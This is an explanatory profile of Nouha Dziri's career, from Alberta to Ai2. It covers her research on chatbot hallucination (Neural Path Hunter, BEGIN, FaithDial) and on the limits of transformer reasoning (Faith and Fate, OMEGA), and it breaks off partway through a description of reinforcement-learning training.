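# Nouha Dziri: career and research, from the University of Alberta to the Allen Institute for AI

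## Who is Nouha Dziri, and what path led from Alberta to Ai2?

Nouha Dziri is a computer scientist who studies why language models fail and how to make them safer. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text, which lets it write text. Dziri earned a doctorate at the University of Alberta in Edmonton, Canada, and joined the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) in November 2022. Ai2 is a nonprofit research institute in Seattle that publishes open models, data and code.

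Dziri's doctorate dealt mainly with hallucination, in which a model states something that is false or that its source does not support. At Ai2, Dziri has worked in two areas. The first is how well transformers can solve problems that take many steps. *Faith and Fate* (2023) tests them on tasks such as long multiplication. The second is safety and post-training. Post-training comes after next-word prediction and teaches a model to follow instructions, reason and refuse harmful requests. Some of the work in this second area contributed to OLMo, the family of language models that Ai2 releases with their weights, data and code.

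Almost all of this research was done by teams, often with a dozen or more authors. In this field, the first author has usually done most of the work and the last has usually supervised it. The author list alone does not show how much those in the middle contributed.

### Alberta, New York and Montreal

The dates below come from Dziri's CV, except the end dates of the doctorate and the Microsoft internship, which are incorrect there.

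| Dates | Post or degree | Supervisor or advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Sept 2016 – June 2018 | Master's, University of Alberta | Osmar Zaiane |
| Sept 2018 – spring 2023 | Doctorate, University of Alberta | Osmar Zaiane |
| May – Aug 2019 | Research intern, Google Research, New York | Diyi Yang, Tom Kwiatkowski, Eva Schlinger |
| Oct 2019 – probably May 2020 | Research intern, Microsoft Research Montreal | Alessandro Sordoni, Hannes Schulz, Geoffrey Gordon, Shikhar Sharma |
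| June – Sept 2020 | Research intern, Google Research, New York | Tal Linzen, Hannah Rashkin, David Reitter |
| May 2021 – Apr 2022 | Visiting researcher, Mila/McGill, Montreal | Siva Reddy |
| Jan – May 2022 | Student researcher, Google Research, New York | Tal Linzen, David Reitter, Hannah Rashkin |
| Nov 2022 – June 2023 | Postdoctoral researcher, Ai2 | Yejin Choi |
| From Aug 2023 | Research scientist, Ai2 | Yejin Choi |

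Dziri's master's thesis, *Response Generation for an Open-ended Conversational Agent*, was about chatbots that can talk about anything, rather than ones that book a table or a flight, and Dziri continued to work on them in the years that followed. The Tunisian Ministry of Higher Education awarded Dziri scholarships for both degrees, $44,000 for the master's and $70,000 for the doctorate. In early papers, Dziri, Zaiane and Ehsan Kamalloo studied whether a chatbot's reply is coherent with the conversation before it. In 2019 they proposed judging this by entailment, which means that one sentence follows from another. Dziri later studied whether the replies were true.

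Dziri's project during the first summer at Google had little to do with either question. In an older version of the CV, Dziri describes it as an analysis of persuasion, specifically how a request's properties and its audience's characteristics interact to determine whether it succeeds. Dziri gave a talk on the project at Google in August 2019, but neither CV lists a paper on the subject.

Dziri next interned at Microsoft Research Montreal. Both versions of the CV list the internship as running from October 2019 to May 2019, which is impossible. It probably ended in May 2020, since Dziri gave a talk at Microsoft Research on the internship's topic in November 2019 and began the next post, back at Google, in June 2020.

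That topic was mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one thing tells you about another. In a conversation, it can measure how much the earlier turns tell you about the ones that follow. A reply like "I don't know" fits almost any conversation and so carries very little of it, which is why training a model to maximise mutual information should push it towards replies that are specific and coherent. The trouble is that the quantity is hard to estimate when there is a lot of it. The Montreal team's method, DEMI, splits the job up. If a context has two parts, *x*₁ and *x*₂, and *y* is what follows, the chain rule of information theory gives

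I(*x*₁, *x*₂; *y*) = I(*x*₁; *y*) + I(*x*₂; *y* | *x*₁).

The last term is what the second part adds once the first is known. DEMI bounds each term separately and adds the bounds, because several smaller estimates may capture more of the total than one large estimate would. The paper appeared in 2021 at ICML, a leading machine learning conference. Sordoni is the first author and Dziri the second, though Dziri's CV lists Sordoni, Dziri and Schulz as equal contributors.

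In the summer of 2020, Dziri's research shifted from the coherence of chatbot replies to whether they keep to the sources they draw on. With Linzen, Rashkin and Reitter at Google, Dziri built BEGIN, a benchmark (a standard test set) for checking this. Dziri is first author of the BEGIN paper, whose title used "groundedness" in the 2021 preprint and "attribution" in the version a journal published in 2022. Dziri returned to Google in 2022 and continued this work under the same three advisers.

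By then Dziri was also a visitor at Mila, the Montreal AI institute, and McGill University, working with Siva Reddy. The two appointments overlapped from January to April 2022. During the year in Montreal, Dziri worked on an audit of hallucinations in the datasets that researchers used to train chatbots, and then on a cleaner dataset, FaithDial. Dziri is the first author of both papers and Reddy is the last. Sivan Milton, a McGill linguistics undergraduate whom Dziri mentored during the visit, co-authored both.

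Both CVs list a tentative thesis title, *Towards Building Faithful Dialogue Systems*. The university's record lists the final title, *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models*, and a spring 2023 graduation. The newer CV lists December 2022 as the end of the doctorate, while the older one lists fall 2022 as the expected date. So the Ai2 postdoc began some months before the degree was formally complete.

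The abstract of Dziri's thesis starts with DEMI, a way to make replies more coherent, interesting and diverse. The work on hallucination follows, beginning with Neural Path Hunter, a method that corrects a draft reply by querying a store of facts, and continuing with BEGIN, the audit and FaithDial. All of this grew out of internships with hosts outside Alberta, except Neural Path Hunter, which Dziri wrote with Andrea Madotto, Zaiane and Avishek Joey Bose.

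### Ai2 and a wider circle of co-authors

Dziri was a postdoc at Ai2 with the Mosaic research group, according to a speaker's biography on the conference-video site Underline. Yejin Choi, Dziri's adviser at Ai2, worked with the same group. Dziri took a permanent post there in August 2023. On a homepage whose latest news item dates from October 2024, Dziri describes working with Choi as a research scientist and co-leading "the safety and post-training effort" for OLMo.

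The move changed how Dziri published, as the *Nouha Dziri* page in the computer science bibliography dblp shows. Counting a preprint and its published version as one paper, the page lists eight papers up to 2022. Dziri is first author of six and an equal contributor to a seventh, DEMI. Of the 36 papers listed for 2023 to 2025, Dziri is first author of one, *Faith and Fate*, which has 16 authors. Dziri is last author of four others, including WildGuard and WildTeaming, two 2024 safety projects whose first authors are Seungju Han and Liwei Jiang, and a middle author of the remaining 31. By the usual convention of author order, this is the pattern of a researcher who has gone from running experiments to advising on them and contributing to large joint projects, so calling any of the later results Dziri's own requires care.

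Dziri's co-authors changed as well. Zaiane and Reddy do not appear after 2022, but Kamalloo does. Kamalloo was first author of a 2023 paper with Dziri on evaluating question answering, and the ACL Anthology's *Nouha Dziri* page lists them both among the editors of the proceedings of a 2025 workshop on language model agents. At Ai2, Dziri's main co-author was Choi, who is on 19 of the 36 papers. Liwei Jiang is on 14, Ximing Lu on ten and Maarten Sap on seven.

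Dziri's collaborators changed again in 2025. Choi is a coauthor on one of the ten papers that first appeared that year. Three others are studies of mathematical reasoning and programming, with Yiyou Sun as first author and Dawn Song, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, as last. Dziri is listed just before Song on all three. A fourth paper with Song, the Singapore Consensus on research priorities in AI safety, has dozens of authors, so it is weaker evidence of a working partnership. The three reasoning papers show that Dziri had not given up reasoning research for safety work, regardless of job title.

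In 2024 Dziri also co-organised "System 2 Reasoning At Scale", a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. In 2025 Dziri co-edited the system demonstration papers for NAACL, the North American conference on computational linguistics. Dziri's homepage also lists a post as senior area chair for ethics, bias and fairness at that year's ACL, the field's main international meeting.

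### Ai2 in 2026, and Dziri's present post

Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded Ai2 in 2014. In 2026 the institute lost much of its leadership. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported that Ali Farhadi was stepping down after two and a half years as chief executive and that Sophie Lebrecht, the chief operating officer, was leaving too. The jobs site Simplify puts Farhadi's exit in March. Peter Clark, a founding member of the institute, became interim chief executive, a role Clark had already filled after the first chief executive left in 2022. (Clark is also the last author of *Self-Refine*, a 2023 paper on which Dziri is one of the middle authors.)

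Money was part of the reason. Board chair Bill Hilf told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, which is very hard inside a nonprofit, where the board has to ask whether keeping pace with technology giants is a good use of philanthropic dollars. Hilf added that OLMo would continue and that all programmes for 2026 were fully funded. GeekWire later reported in *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers* that Ai2's main backer is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a $3.1 billion foundation that favours applied uses of AI over building costly frontier models.

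Nathan Lambert, first author of RewardBench and Tülu 3, two 2024 post-training projects on which Dziri is a middle author, also announced leaving Ai2, in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. Lambert writes that it was clear after the release of OLMo 3 that changes were coming, and that he "never got a big post-training project off the ground after that", though colleagues did good work in the spring of 2026. This is one participant's view and doesn't mention Dziri, but it suggests that the effort she described co-leading in 2024 had changed by 2026.

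Choi seems to have moved as well. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (Park, Kim and colleagues, July 2026), from the South Korean company Upstage, lists both Choi and Seungju Han, the first author of WildGuard, as contributors affiliated with Stanford. The collaboration with Choi at Ai2 that the homepage describes has therefore probably ended, at least in that form.

Ai2 is still active. In October and November 2026, Ai2 (2026) announced a simulator for robot learning, a climate-modelling project with Google and a new version of its satellite-data models. It also took part in COLM, a conference on language models. Most of this work is the applied science its funder prefers.

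Dziri's current employer is uncertain. The Singapore Conference on AI's *Nouha Dziri* (2025), a page on a government website dated 26 April 2025, lists Dziri as "Safety Lead, Allen Institute, US". Dziri's (2025) profile on Bluesky, a social network, reads "Research Scientist at Ai2", but the latest post there is from 30 May 2025. ICLR's *Nouha Dziri* (2026) lists an invited talk at a workshop on multimodal models that year but no employer. In September 2026, Mila's directory entry *Nouha Dziri* read "Independent visiting researcher" and listed language models, agents and reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model's better outputs) as topics. Dziri could hold a visiting position alongside a job elsewhere, as in 2022, when Dziri was at both Mila and Google.

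No statement by Dziri from the second half of 2026 has surfaced to confirm whether Dziri still works at Ai2. Other people's departures and a quiet social media account are not evidence that Dziri has left. The latest dated listing of the job is the Singapore one, from April 2025.

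## What did the doctoral research find about why chatbots make things up?

Most of Dziri's doctoral research is about knowledge-grounded dialogue, in which a chatbot receives a document along with the conversation and has to base its reply on that document, often just a sentence or two from Wikipedia. A reply is faithful if it says only what the document supports. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, define this in terms of logic. A reply *u* is faithful to a body of knowledge *K* if some non-empty part of *K*, called Γ, entails it:

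Γ ⊨ *u*, which means that *u* cannot be false if everything in Γ is true.

In one exchange from the same paper, someone who is afraid of sharks but would love to learn to surf asks whether the other speaker surfs. The document is a sentence defining surfing. The original reply, written by a person playing the chatbot's part, is that the speaker absolutely loves to surf. Nothing in the document supports that, so it is a hallucination. The corrected reply explains that a bot cannot surf and then describes what a surfer does. (Strictly, the document doesn't mention a bot either, but the dataset's rules allow it.)

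Under this definition, a correct fact that is missing from the document still counts as a hallucination, so the figures below can include true replies. The chatbots in these studies are also tiny by 2026 standards, so their error rates are out of date.

### From coherence to facts

Dziri's earlier work was about chatbots that contradict themselves, such as one that mentions three cats and then, when asked how many it has, says it has none. In *Evaluating Coherence in Dialogue Systems using Entailment* (2019), equal first authors Dziri and Kamalloo and their colleagues trained models to judge whether a reply follows from the conversation so far (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). To avoid paying people for labels, the team built 1.1 million training examples automatically. For example, they labelled a conversation's real next line as entailment and a line from elsewhere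 as neutral.

The better of their two models agreed with human judges on 55% of replies from chatbots trained on Reddit conversations and 50% of replies from those trained on film subtitles. In the doctoral thesis *Towards Building Coherent and Faithful Conversational Models*, Dziri writes that the approach was not efficient at detecting hallucination. It compares a reply only with the conversation, so it can miss a false reply that fits.

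In *Neural Path Hunter*, Dziri, Madotto and colleagues (2021) added a source of facts to check against, a knowledge graph, which stores facts as triples such as (*The BFG*, written by, Roald Dahl). The team first had people check 1,500 replies from GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI language model that the team had trained further on conversations paired with such facts. Most of the hallucinations introduced something that the graph did not contain, typically a wrong name. The hallucination rate also depended heavily on how the model chose its words. When it always took the most likely next word, 21% of replies contained a hallucination, compared with 40% when it drew at random from the 20 most likely.

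Neural Path Hunter corrects a reply after the chatbot has produced it. In one example the conversation is about Roald Dahl, and the chatbot's reply credits Dahl with *The Time Machine* and *The Invisible Man*, which are by H. G. Wells. The correction has four steps:

1. A critic, which is a model that labels each word as sound or suspect, marks the two titles.
2. The program blanks out the titles, and a language model uses the surrounding text to compute a list of numbers representing what belongs in each gap.
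3. A second language model turns those numbers into a query for each gap, taking account of the name already found for the gap before.
4. The program scores the entries in the nearby part of the graph against each query and inserts the best match. The reply now credits Dahl with *The BFG* and *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

No labelled data existed for training the critic, so the team made some by altering good replies. They replaced names with others of the same kind, or swapped subject and object, turning "the author wrote the novel" into "the novel wrote the author", for example. They tested the critic on 500 replies in which people had marked the hallucinations. It found 61% of the hallucinated text, and 83% of the text it flagged was hallucinated.

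The team reports an average relative gain in faithfulness of 20.35% across three chatbots, whose individual gains were 9%, 18% and 34%. They measured this with FeQA, which turns a reply into questions and checks whether the source gives the same answers. The paper's conclusion gives 20.35% as the gain for plain GPT-2, but that model's gain was 9%. Human judges saw a larger effect. Among 200 GPT-2 replies that the critic had flagged, the share they judged to contain hallucinations fell from 97.5% to 56.5% after correction, with a small loss of fluency. The method needs a graph that covers the conversation, and it can only replace names.

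The errors may have come from the training data. The same paper reports that 54.8% of the human-written replies in the training dataset mentioned things that neither the conversation nor the nearby facts in the graph supported.

### The audit of the training data

In *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022) followed this up by auditing three datasets commonly used to train chatbots. Wizard of Wikipedia covers many topics, CMU-DoG is about films, and TopicalChat draws on Reddit and news articles as well as Wikipedia. In all three, paid workers chatted with each other while looking at a text they had to use.

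Two linguists labelled 200 replies from each dataset, using five categories:

- **Entailment:** the document supports the whole reply.
- **Hallucination:** the document does not support the reply.
- **Partial hallucination:** the document supports only part of the reply.
- **Generic:** the reply has no factual content, such as "Sounds good".
- **Uncooperative:** the document supports the reply, but the reply is misleading or does not fit the conversation.

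The annotators also recorded the purpose of each reply, such as giving objective information or sharing an opinion or personal experience. On Wizard of Wikipedia, their agreement on the five categories was 0.89, where 1 is perfect. Four crowdworkers then labelled another 4,000 replies from that dataset to check the results from the small sample.

In every dataset, more than 60% of the replies were wholly or partly hallucinated. For Wizard of Wikipedia, crowdworkers put the figure at 74.4% and linguists at 62%. Between 51% and 62% of the hallucinations, depending on the dataset, were people sharing opinions, feelings or experiences, so the totals don't mean that most replies were false. The workers who wrote the replies had little incentive to stick to the text, and many ignored it.

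To find out what chatbots learn from such data, the team trained GPT-2, DoHA and CTRL on each dataset. DoHA processes the document and the conversation separately, and CTRL adds control codes that steer replies towards objective statements that the document supports. The same linguists labelled 200 replies from each system on each dataset. The table gives the percentage of replies that were wholly or partly hallucinated.

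| Dataset | Human replies | GPT-2 | DoHA | CTRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wizard of Wikipedia | 62.0 | 81.2 | 68.5 | 36.0 |
| CMU-DoG | 66.5 | 81.5 | 72.5 | 67.0 |
| TopicalChat | 63.9 | 79.0 | 78.0 | 65.2 |

GPT-2 hallucinated 15 to 19 percentage points more often than the people whose replies it was trained on, which the team calls amplification. The evidence is weaker for the other two systems. With samples of 200, a gap of up to about nine points could be chance, and DoHA's gap is larger than that only on TopicalChat. The comparison is also a little uneven, because the human replies came from the training conversations and the systems' replies came from the test conversations.

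CTRL did much better than people on Wizard of Wikipedia, but the linguists called 42% of its replies uncooperative, compared with 8.5% of the human ones. This was often because CTRL had copied chunks of the document without regard to the conversation.

Dziri and colleagues suggested several reasons for amplification but tested none of them. During training, for instance, a model always continues from text that people wrote, so it gets no practice at recovering from its own mistakes. Randomness in choosing words and habits picked up from web text may also contribute.

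### FaithDial: the same conversations, corrected

If the data were a large part of the problem, better data should help. Dziri and colleagues therefore hired ten workers, after a qualifying test and several trial rounds, to correct Wizard of Wikipedia. When a reply contained a hallucination, the workers replaced the unsupported part with information from the document, in their own words. If the document did not answer the question, they had to say so in the new reply and then offer something relevant. They also added substance to generic replies and made uncooperative ones fit the conversation. If an edit meant that the other speaker's next line no longer made sense, they rewrote that line too.

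The result, FaithDial, has 50,761 turns in 5,649 conversations. The workers changed 84.7% of the replies on the chatbot's side and 28.1% of the lines on the user's side. In a check of 500 edited replies, 94.4% were faithful, compared with 20.9% in the original dataset.

The team first used FaithDial to train a hallucination detector. The FaithDial abstract reports a gain of 12.8 points in F1 on BEGIN, a test set described below. F1 combines the share of hallucinations a detector finds with the share of its detections that are correct. The reported gain matches the new detector's lead over one trained on DECODE, a dataset of contradictions in dialogue, which was the weakest of three alternatives. Its lead over the strongest, trained on the general-purpose inference dataset MNLI, was 10.5 points. The paper's results table labels these scores accuracy, not F1.

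FaithDial had a clearer effect on the chatbots themselves. The team trained T5, a language model from Google, on either the original or the corrected conversations, and people rated 200 replies from each version. Hallucinations fell from 55.8% of replies to 23.2% with the corrected conversations, even though FaithDial is about a third as large as the original dataset. Replies were also rated more cooperative (3.63, up from 2.97) and more engaging (2.33, up from 1.72) on a scale from 1 to 4. The best version, which the team also trained to tell faithful replies from hallucinated ones, hallucinated in 19.9% of replies. It responded properly to 83.2% of questions that the document could not answer, compared with 33.3% for a model trained on the original data with a method for filtering out noisy examples.

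The improvement carried over to other datasets. On TopicalChat, the model trained on FaithDial hallucinated in 41.0% of replies, compared with 71.4% for one trained on TopicalChat itself. On CMU-DoG, the figures were 48.4% and 68.4%. However, raters found the FaithDial model somewhat less cooperative on both datasets.

The T5 model trained on FaithDial produced unfaithful replies 4.3% of the time according to the team's own detector, but 23.2% of the time according to human raters.

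### BEGIN: testing the measures

Dziri had already worked on this problem at Google. *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems* (2021), by Dziri, Hannah Rashkin and colleagues, introduced BEGIN to test whether automatic measures of faithfulness work. Dziri and Rashkin were equal first authors. BEGIN contains about 12,000 replies from four chatbots trained on the three datasets that the audit later examined. Three people labelled each reply as fully supported by its document, not fully supported, or generic. About 70% were not fully supported.

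The team ran eight measures on these replies, ranging from counts of shared words to trained classifiers, and found that all of them depended heavily on word overlap. On average, every measure gave a higher score to unsupported replies that copied phrases from the document than to supported replies that paraphrased it.

In one of BEGIN's examples, the document names Ringo Starr and George Carlin among the narrators of *Thomas the Tank Engine* and separately gives the number of *Pokémon* episodes. The chatbot takes these names from the document and replies that Starr created *Pokémon* and Carlin directed it, though neither claim is in the document.

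Scores were less reliable for longer documents. The texts average 27 words in Wizard of Wikipedia, 215 in CMU-DoG and 271 in TopicalChat, and in the latter two datasets supported and unsupported replies received nearly identical scores. Measures based on word overlap or similar meaning also tended to rank generic replies below unsupported ones, although a chatbot that replies "I'm not sure" does less harm than one that invents an answer. None of the classifiers scored above 46% on F1, while individual human labellers matched the majority label more than 95% of the time.

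For this reason, the human ratings in the Neural Path Hunter and FaithDial papers are better evidence than the automatic scores. The eight measures did not include FeQA, but they did include Q², which similarly uses questions and answers. Q² was better than the others at telling supported paraphrases from unsupported ones, but it could not separate generic replies from unsupported ones.

### Do the findings apply to models trained on the web?

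In the thesis, Dziri argues that even a model designed to resist hallucination "will be ultimately bounded by the data quality". FaithDial is the best evidence for this, because hallucinations fell by more than half when the data changed and the model stayed the same.

But the same research shows that data is only part of the explanation. GPT-2's hallucination rate nearly doubled with a different method of choosing words, even though the data stayed the same. After the clean-up, T5 still hallucinated in about 23% of its replies, although the team found hallucinations in only 5.6% of the edited replies it checked. These results support Dziri and colleagues' conclusion in the audit that models, as well as datasets, contribute to hallucination.

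GPT-2 and T5 had both learned from large amounts of web text before the team trained them on dialogue, and FaithDial replaced only the data for that small, final stage. It therefore shows that a modest amount of careful data in post-training can change how a web-trained model behaves. Fine-Grained RLHF, a later project that Dziri worked on, used factual errors as a training signal at the same stage. FaithDial provides much less evidence about whether cleaning up the web text itself would help, and the web is too large to edit by hand the way ten workers edited Wizard of Wikipedia.

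The meaning of "hallucination" also changes here. The survey *Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) finds no single definition in the literature. In Wizard of Wikipedia, an opinion that the document does not support is an error, but on a blog it is just an opinion because there is no document for it to be faithful to. For a model trained on the web, the closest equivalent to such an error is false or outdated text. In an outdated example from Dziri's thesis, GPT-2 named Donald Trump when asked who the US president was, which had been right until 2021 but was wrong when Dziri wrote.

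More recent theory suggests that models would make things up even if their training text contained no errors. The software company Arize summarises a talk by Santosh Vempala on an OpenAI paper, *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. The main result is a lower bound:

hallucination rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − correction terms.

The misclassification rate is how often a model would make mistakes if it had to sort valid statements from plausible but invalid ones. Where the training data contain too little about a subject to tell the two apart, the model will produce some invalid statements. Cleaning the data does not supply the missing information that causes these errors.

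Dziri did not expect better data to be enough either. The thesis argues that making models larger and training them to predict the next word will not make them trustworthy. Dziri proposes "knowledge models" that justify their answers, and datasets that people keep correcting, the way programmers fix open-source software.

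## What did the work at Ai2 show about the limits of reasoning, and does it still hold?

At Ai2, Dziri turned from studying chatbots that misreport documents to studying models that get long calculations wrong. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), she and her colleagues asked why models that impressed people on hard tasks failed at multiplying three-digit numbers. Dziri shared first authorship with Ximing Lu and Melanie Sclar. The team concluded that transformers, the neural network design behind most language models, largely solve such problems by matching them to fragments of calculations in their training data, without learning the general procedure. Later studies, including two that Dziri helped to supervise, have narrowed that claim.

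### Accuracy on three tasks

The paper is about compositional tasks, which have to be broken into steps whose results are then combined. The team chose three:

- Multiplying two numbers of up to five digits each.
- Logic grid puzzles, in which clues such as "Arnold is in the third house" determine who lives where and owns what.
- A dynamic programming problem, meaning one that a program solves by reusing the answers to smaller versions of it. The task is to pick numbers from a list so that their sum is as large as possible, without picking two neighbours. From 3, 2, 1, 5, 2, the best choice is 3 and 5.

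Between January and May 2023 the team tested OpenAI's GPT-4, ChatGPT and GPT-3, as well as the open models FlanT5 and LLaMA. On all three tasks, accuracy fell towards zero as the problems grew. Quanta Magazine's *Chatbot Software Begins to Face Fundamental Limitations*, a January 2025 article that quotes Dziri, gives these figures for GPT-4:

| Problem | Size | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 3 digits × 3 digits | 59% |
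| Multiplication | 4 digits × 4 digits | 4% |
| Logic puzzle | 2 houses, 2 attributes | 100% |
| Logic puzzle | 4 houses, 4 attributes | 10% |
| Logic puzzle | 5 houses, 5 attributes | 0% |

Putting a few worked solutions in the prompt raised GPT-4's accuracy at most sizes, but not on the largest problems.

To test whether the models had just seen too few examples, the team trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplications, 142,000 lists and 41,000 puzzles. (The paper's appendix swaps the last two figures, but the number of possible lists fits the version given here.) GPT-3 then scored almost perfectly on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but failed on larger ones. It got only 2% of 4-by-3-digit multiplications right, although its training had included 3-by-3 and 4-by-2. Training on solutions with every step written out led to the same pattern.

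The team also tested two other explanations. Neural networks sometimes begin to generalise long after they have memorised their training data, which researchers call grokking. The team therefore spent $90,000 training GPT-3 on multiplication well past that point, but the model got no better at larger problems. The failures could also have come from the way models divide numbers into chunks of text, so the team trained a version of GPT-2 from scratch on 90 million multiplications, with each digit as its own chunk. It still failed at multiplying two 3-digit numbers.

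### Matching fragments: the example of 7 × 49

To see where the calculations went wrong, the team represented each one as a computation graph. This is a diagram with a node for every number in the calculation and arrows showing which numbers produce which. For 7 × 49, long multiplication goes like this:

1. 7 × 9 = 63. Write 3 and carry 6.
2. 7 × 4 = 28, and adding the carried 6 gives 34. Write 4 and carry 3.
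3. Join the digits to get 343.

The graph starts from the digits 7, 4 and 9 and ends at 343. Its depth, the length of its longest path, measures how many steps depend on earlier ones. The 34, for example, depends on the carried 6, which depends on the 63.

The first step also appears in 7 × 89 and many other multiplications, so a model could have memorised it without learning to multiply. The team counted how often each test problem's partial calculations had appeared in the training data. For both multiplication and the list problem, these calculations had appeared significantly more often when the model's answer was right.

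On multiplications of 4-digit by 2-digit numbers, a size missing from the step-by-step training data, 82.3% of the correct answers followed working with at least one mistake. The team took this as a sign of memorisation.

Models could also get parts of an answer right by taking shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so it can be found without any carrying. The team measured such shortcuts by relative information gain, the share of the uncertainty about an output digit *Y* that disappears once you know some input digits *X*:

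(H(*Y*) − H(*Y* | *X*)) / H(*Y*), where H measures uncertainty.

The last digits of the two numbers score 1 for the last digit of the product, and their first digits score about 0.79 for the product's first digit. As expected from these scores, models often got the first and last digits of a product right even when the answer as a whole was wrong.

This is good evidence that those models did not follow the multiplication procedure reliably, but weaker evidence about what they did instead, because the team could not look inside OpenAI's models. The team acknowledges that it could show only a correlation between a model's output and the text that came before it.

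### How small errors add up

The paper also has a mathematical argument for why long calculations fail. If each step has a probability ε of being wrong, and errors are independent, the probability that all *n* steps are right is

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With 100 steps that are each right 99% of the time, this is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. With 500 steps it is below 1%.

A second version covers calculations in which each step works on the result of the one before. Let *s*ₙ be the probability of being right after *n* steps, and *c* the highest probability that a wrong result becomes right again by luck. Then

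*s*ₙ ≤ (1 − ε − *c*) *s*ₙ₋₁ + *c*,

and over many steps the upper limit on accuracy approaches *c*/(*c* + ε). If ε is 1% and *c* is 0.1%, that is about 9%.

The argument assumes that the error rate per step stays fixed however long the problem is, and that wrong steps rarely lead to a right answer. The first version also assumes that errors are independent and that the model combines the results perfectly. Dziri and colleagues note that the argument applies not only to transformers but to any system that estimates the steps well but imperfectly, which would include a person working by hand.

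People check their work, though. If checking repaired 9% of wrong results at each step, *c* would be 9% and the long-run limit would rise from 9% to 90%. Tools help by lowering ε, since a calculator almost never gets a multiplication wrong. Even without checking, raising the accuracy of each step from 99% to 99.9% lifts the success rate over 100 steps from 37% to 90%. So the argument shows that unchecked errors make long calculations unreliable, but it doesn't establish a fixed limit on what AI systems can do.

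The team recommended combining transformers with planning modules and with methods that refine a first attempt. Dziri was already working on one such method, *Self-Refine* (March 2023), in which a model criticises its own output and then rewrites it. The average gain across seven tasks was 20 percentage points, according to Dziri's *Publications* page. Another paper listed there, with Linlu Qiu as first author and Dziri second to last, pairs a model that proposes rules with a program that filters them.

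A model can only correct itself if it can recognise a mistake. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023), which lists Peter West first, Dziri third and Choi last among its 14 authors, questions how well models could do that at the time. The team compared how well GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and people could produce an answer with how well they could choose the right one from a list, which the team treated as a test of understanding. On 10 of 13 language datasets, at least one of the models beat people at producing answers but did worse than them at choosing answers. GPT-4 chose the right summary of a news article 100% of the time when the wrong options were obviously wrong, but 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. People stayed accurate in both cases. The models also often gave wrong answers to questions about text they had just written. The team assumed, without testing it, that people would answer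 nearly perfectly about their own writing.

### Dziri on o1 and reasoning

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to work through a problem step by step before answering. OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), a summary of a talk by o1's developers, describes how reinforcement learning taught the model to break problems into parts and correct errors. Niloofar Mireshghallah, a researcher interviewed by the University of Washington (2024), explained that earlier models more or less had to stick with a wrong word once they had produced it, whereas this kind of reasoning lets a model test its own response. This ability bears directly on the assumption that errors are never repaired.

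Dziri responded that month with a blog post, *Have o1 Models Cracked Human Reasoning?* Dziri called it a "speculative exploration" and a chance to answer questions people had been asking about *Faith and Fate*, such as whether language models truly reason and whether they really cannot do simple arithmetic.

Four months later Dziri told Quanta Magazine that models do amazingly well on some tasks and are "shockingly stupid" on others. Dziri said that on hard tasks, models might be unable to reason beyond their training data, or might only approximate an answer. Dziri said of GPT-3's failure on larger puzzles, "It's mimicking something that it has seen". Dziri added that the public doesn't care whether this counts as reasoning, but that researchers need to know how models work to fix them.

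Dziri also discussed the subject in other media. Dziri's press page (2025) lists a July 2024 Science News article about how hard it is to verify claims that models have humanlike abilities. In March 2025 Dziri was the guest on a podcast's first episode, which Women in AI Research's *All Episodes* (2025) summarises as covering reasoning, factuality and ethics.

### Can training take a model beyond what it has seen?

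*Faith and Fate* treated any problem larger than those in training as unfamiliar. Sun, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *OMEGA*, a paper on which Dziri and Song were equal advisers, distinguished three ways in which a mathematics problem can be new:

- **Exploratory:** a harder version of a familiar problem, such as counting rectangles in a 12-sided figure after practising on an octagon.
- **Compositional:** a problem that needs two skills the model learned separately, such as finding common divisors and factorising polynomials.
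- **Transformative:** a problem on which the familiar method becomes hopelessly slow. For example, instead of listing every valid arrangement of some letters, the solver may have to count all arrangements and subtract the invalid ones.

The team wrote 40 programs that generate problems of adjustable difficulty. They first tested four reasoning models from early 2025: DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, o3-mini and o4-mini. Accuracy again fell towards zero as problems got harder, but accumulated mistakes were only part of the reason. In about 38% of wrong responses at the easiest level, the model had found the right answer and then changed it, so self-correction can also introduce errors.

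The team also examined DeepSeek-R1's working on problems where it got the rank of a matrix wrong. Calculation made up about 65% of the working at the easiest level and less than 40% at the hardest, where the model guessed more. The calculations it did do became more accurate as the problems got harder. This revises the 2023 account, which attributed failures to accumulated errors, because a model that guesses instead of calculating fails for a different reason.

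The team then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on easy problems. Its accuracy on logic grid puzzles, which started at 30%, rose by 61 points at the trained difficulty and by 53 points on harder puzzles. GPT-3 had failed on larger puzzles after its training in 2023, so the earlier result doesn't hold for every model and training method. In geometry, however, accuracy rose by 31 points at the trained difficulty and by only 8 on harder problems.

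Combining skills was harder. Training on two skills separately improved both but usually added 6 points or less on problems that needed them together. Accuracy on transformative problems mostly stayed near zero. On the transformative matrix problems, the model scored 70% before training and 30 points lower afterward. The team's explanation is that training can entrench a familiar method at the expense of alternatives.

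Three months later, in *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) took up a related dispute over whether reinforcement learning teaches models new procedures or only makes them more reliable at things they could already do occasionally. To make sure the problems were new, the team adapted *Manufactoria*, a 2010 computer game in which players build factories that sort robots by the coloured tape they carry. They invented a programming language for it and wrote their own puzzles.

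On one family of puzzles, the small open model Qwen3-4B-Instruct failed in all of its 128 attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning couldn't help, because it works by comparing better and worse attempts and here every attempt scored zero. The team therefore trained it in two stages:

1. They gave partial credit for each test that a program passed. After about 100 training steps, progress stalled with almost no complete solutions.
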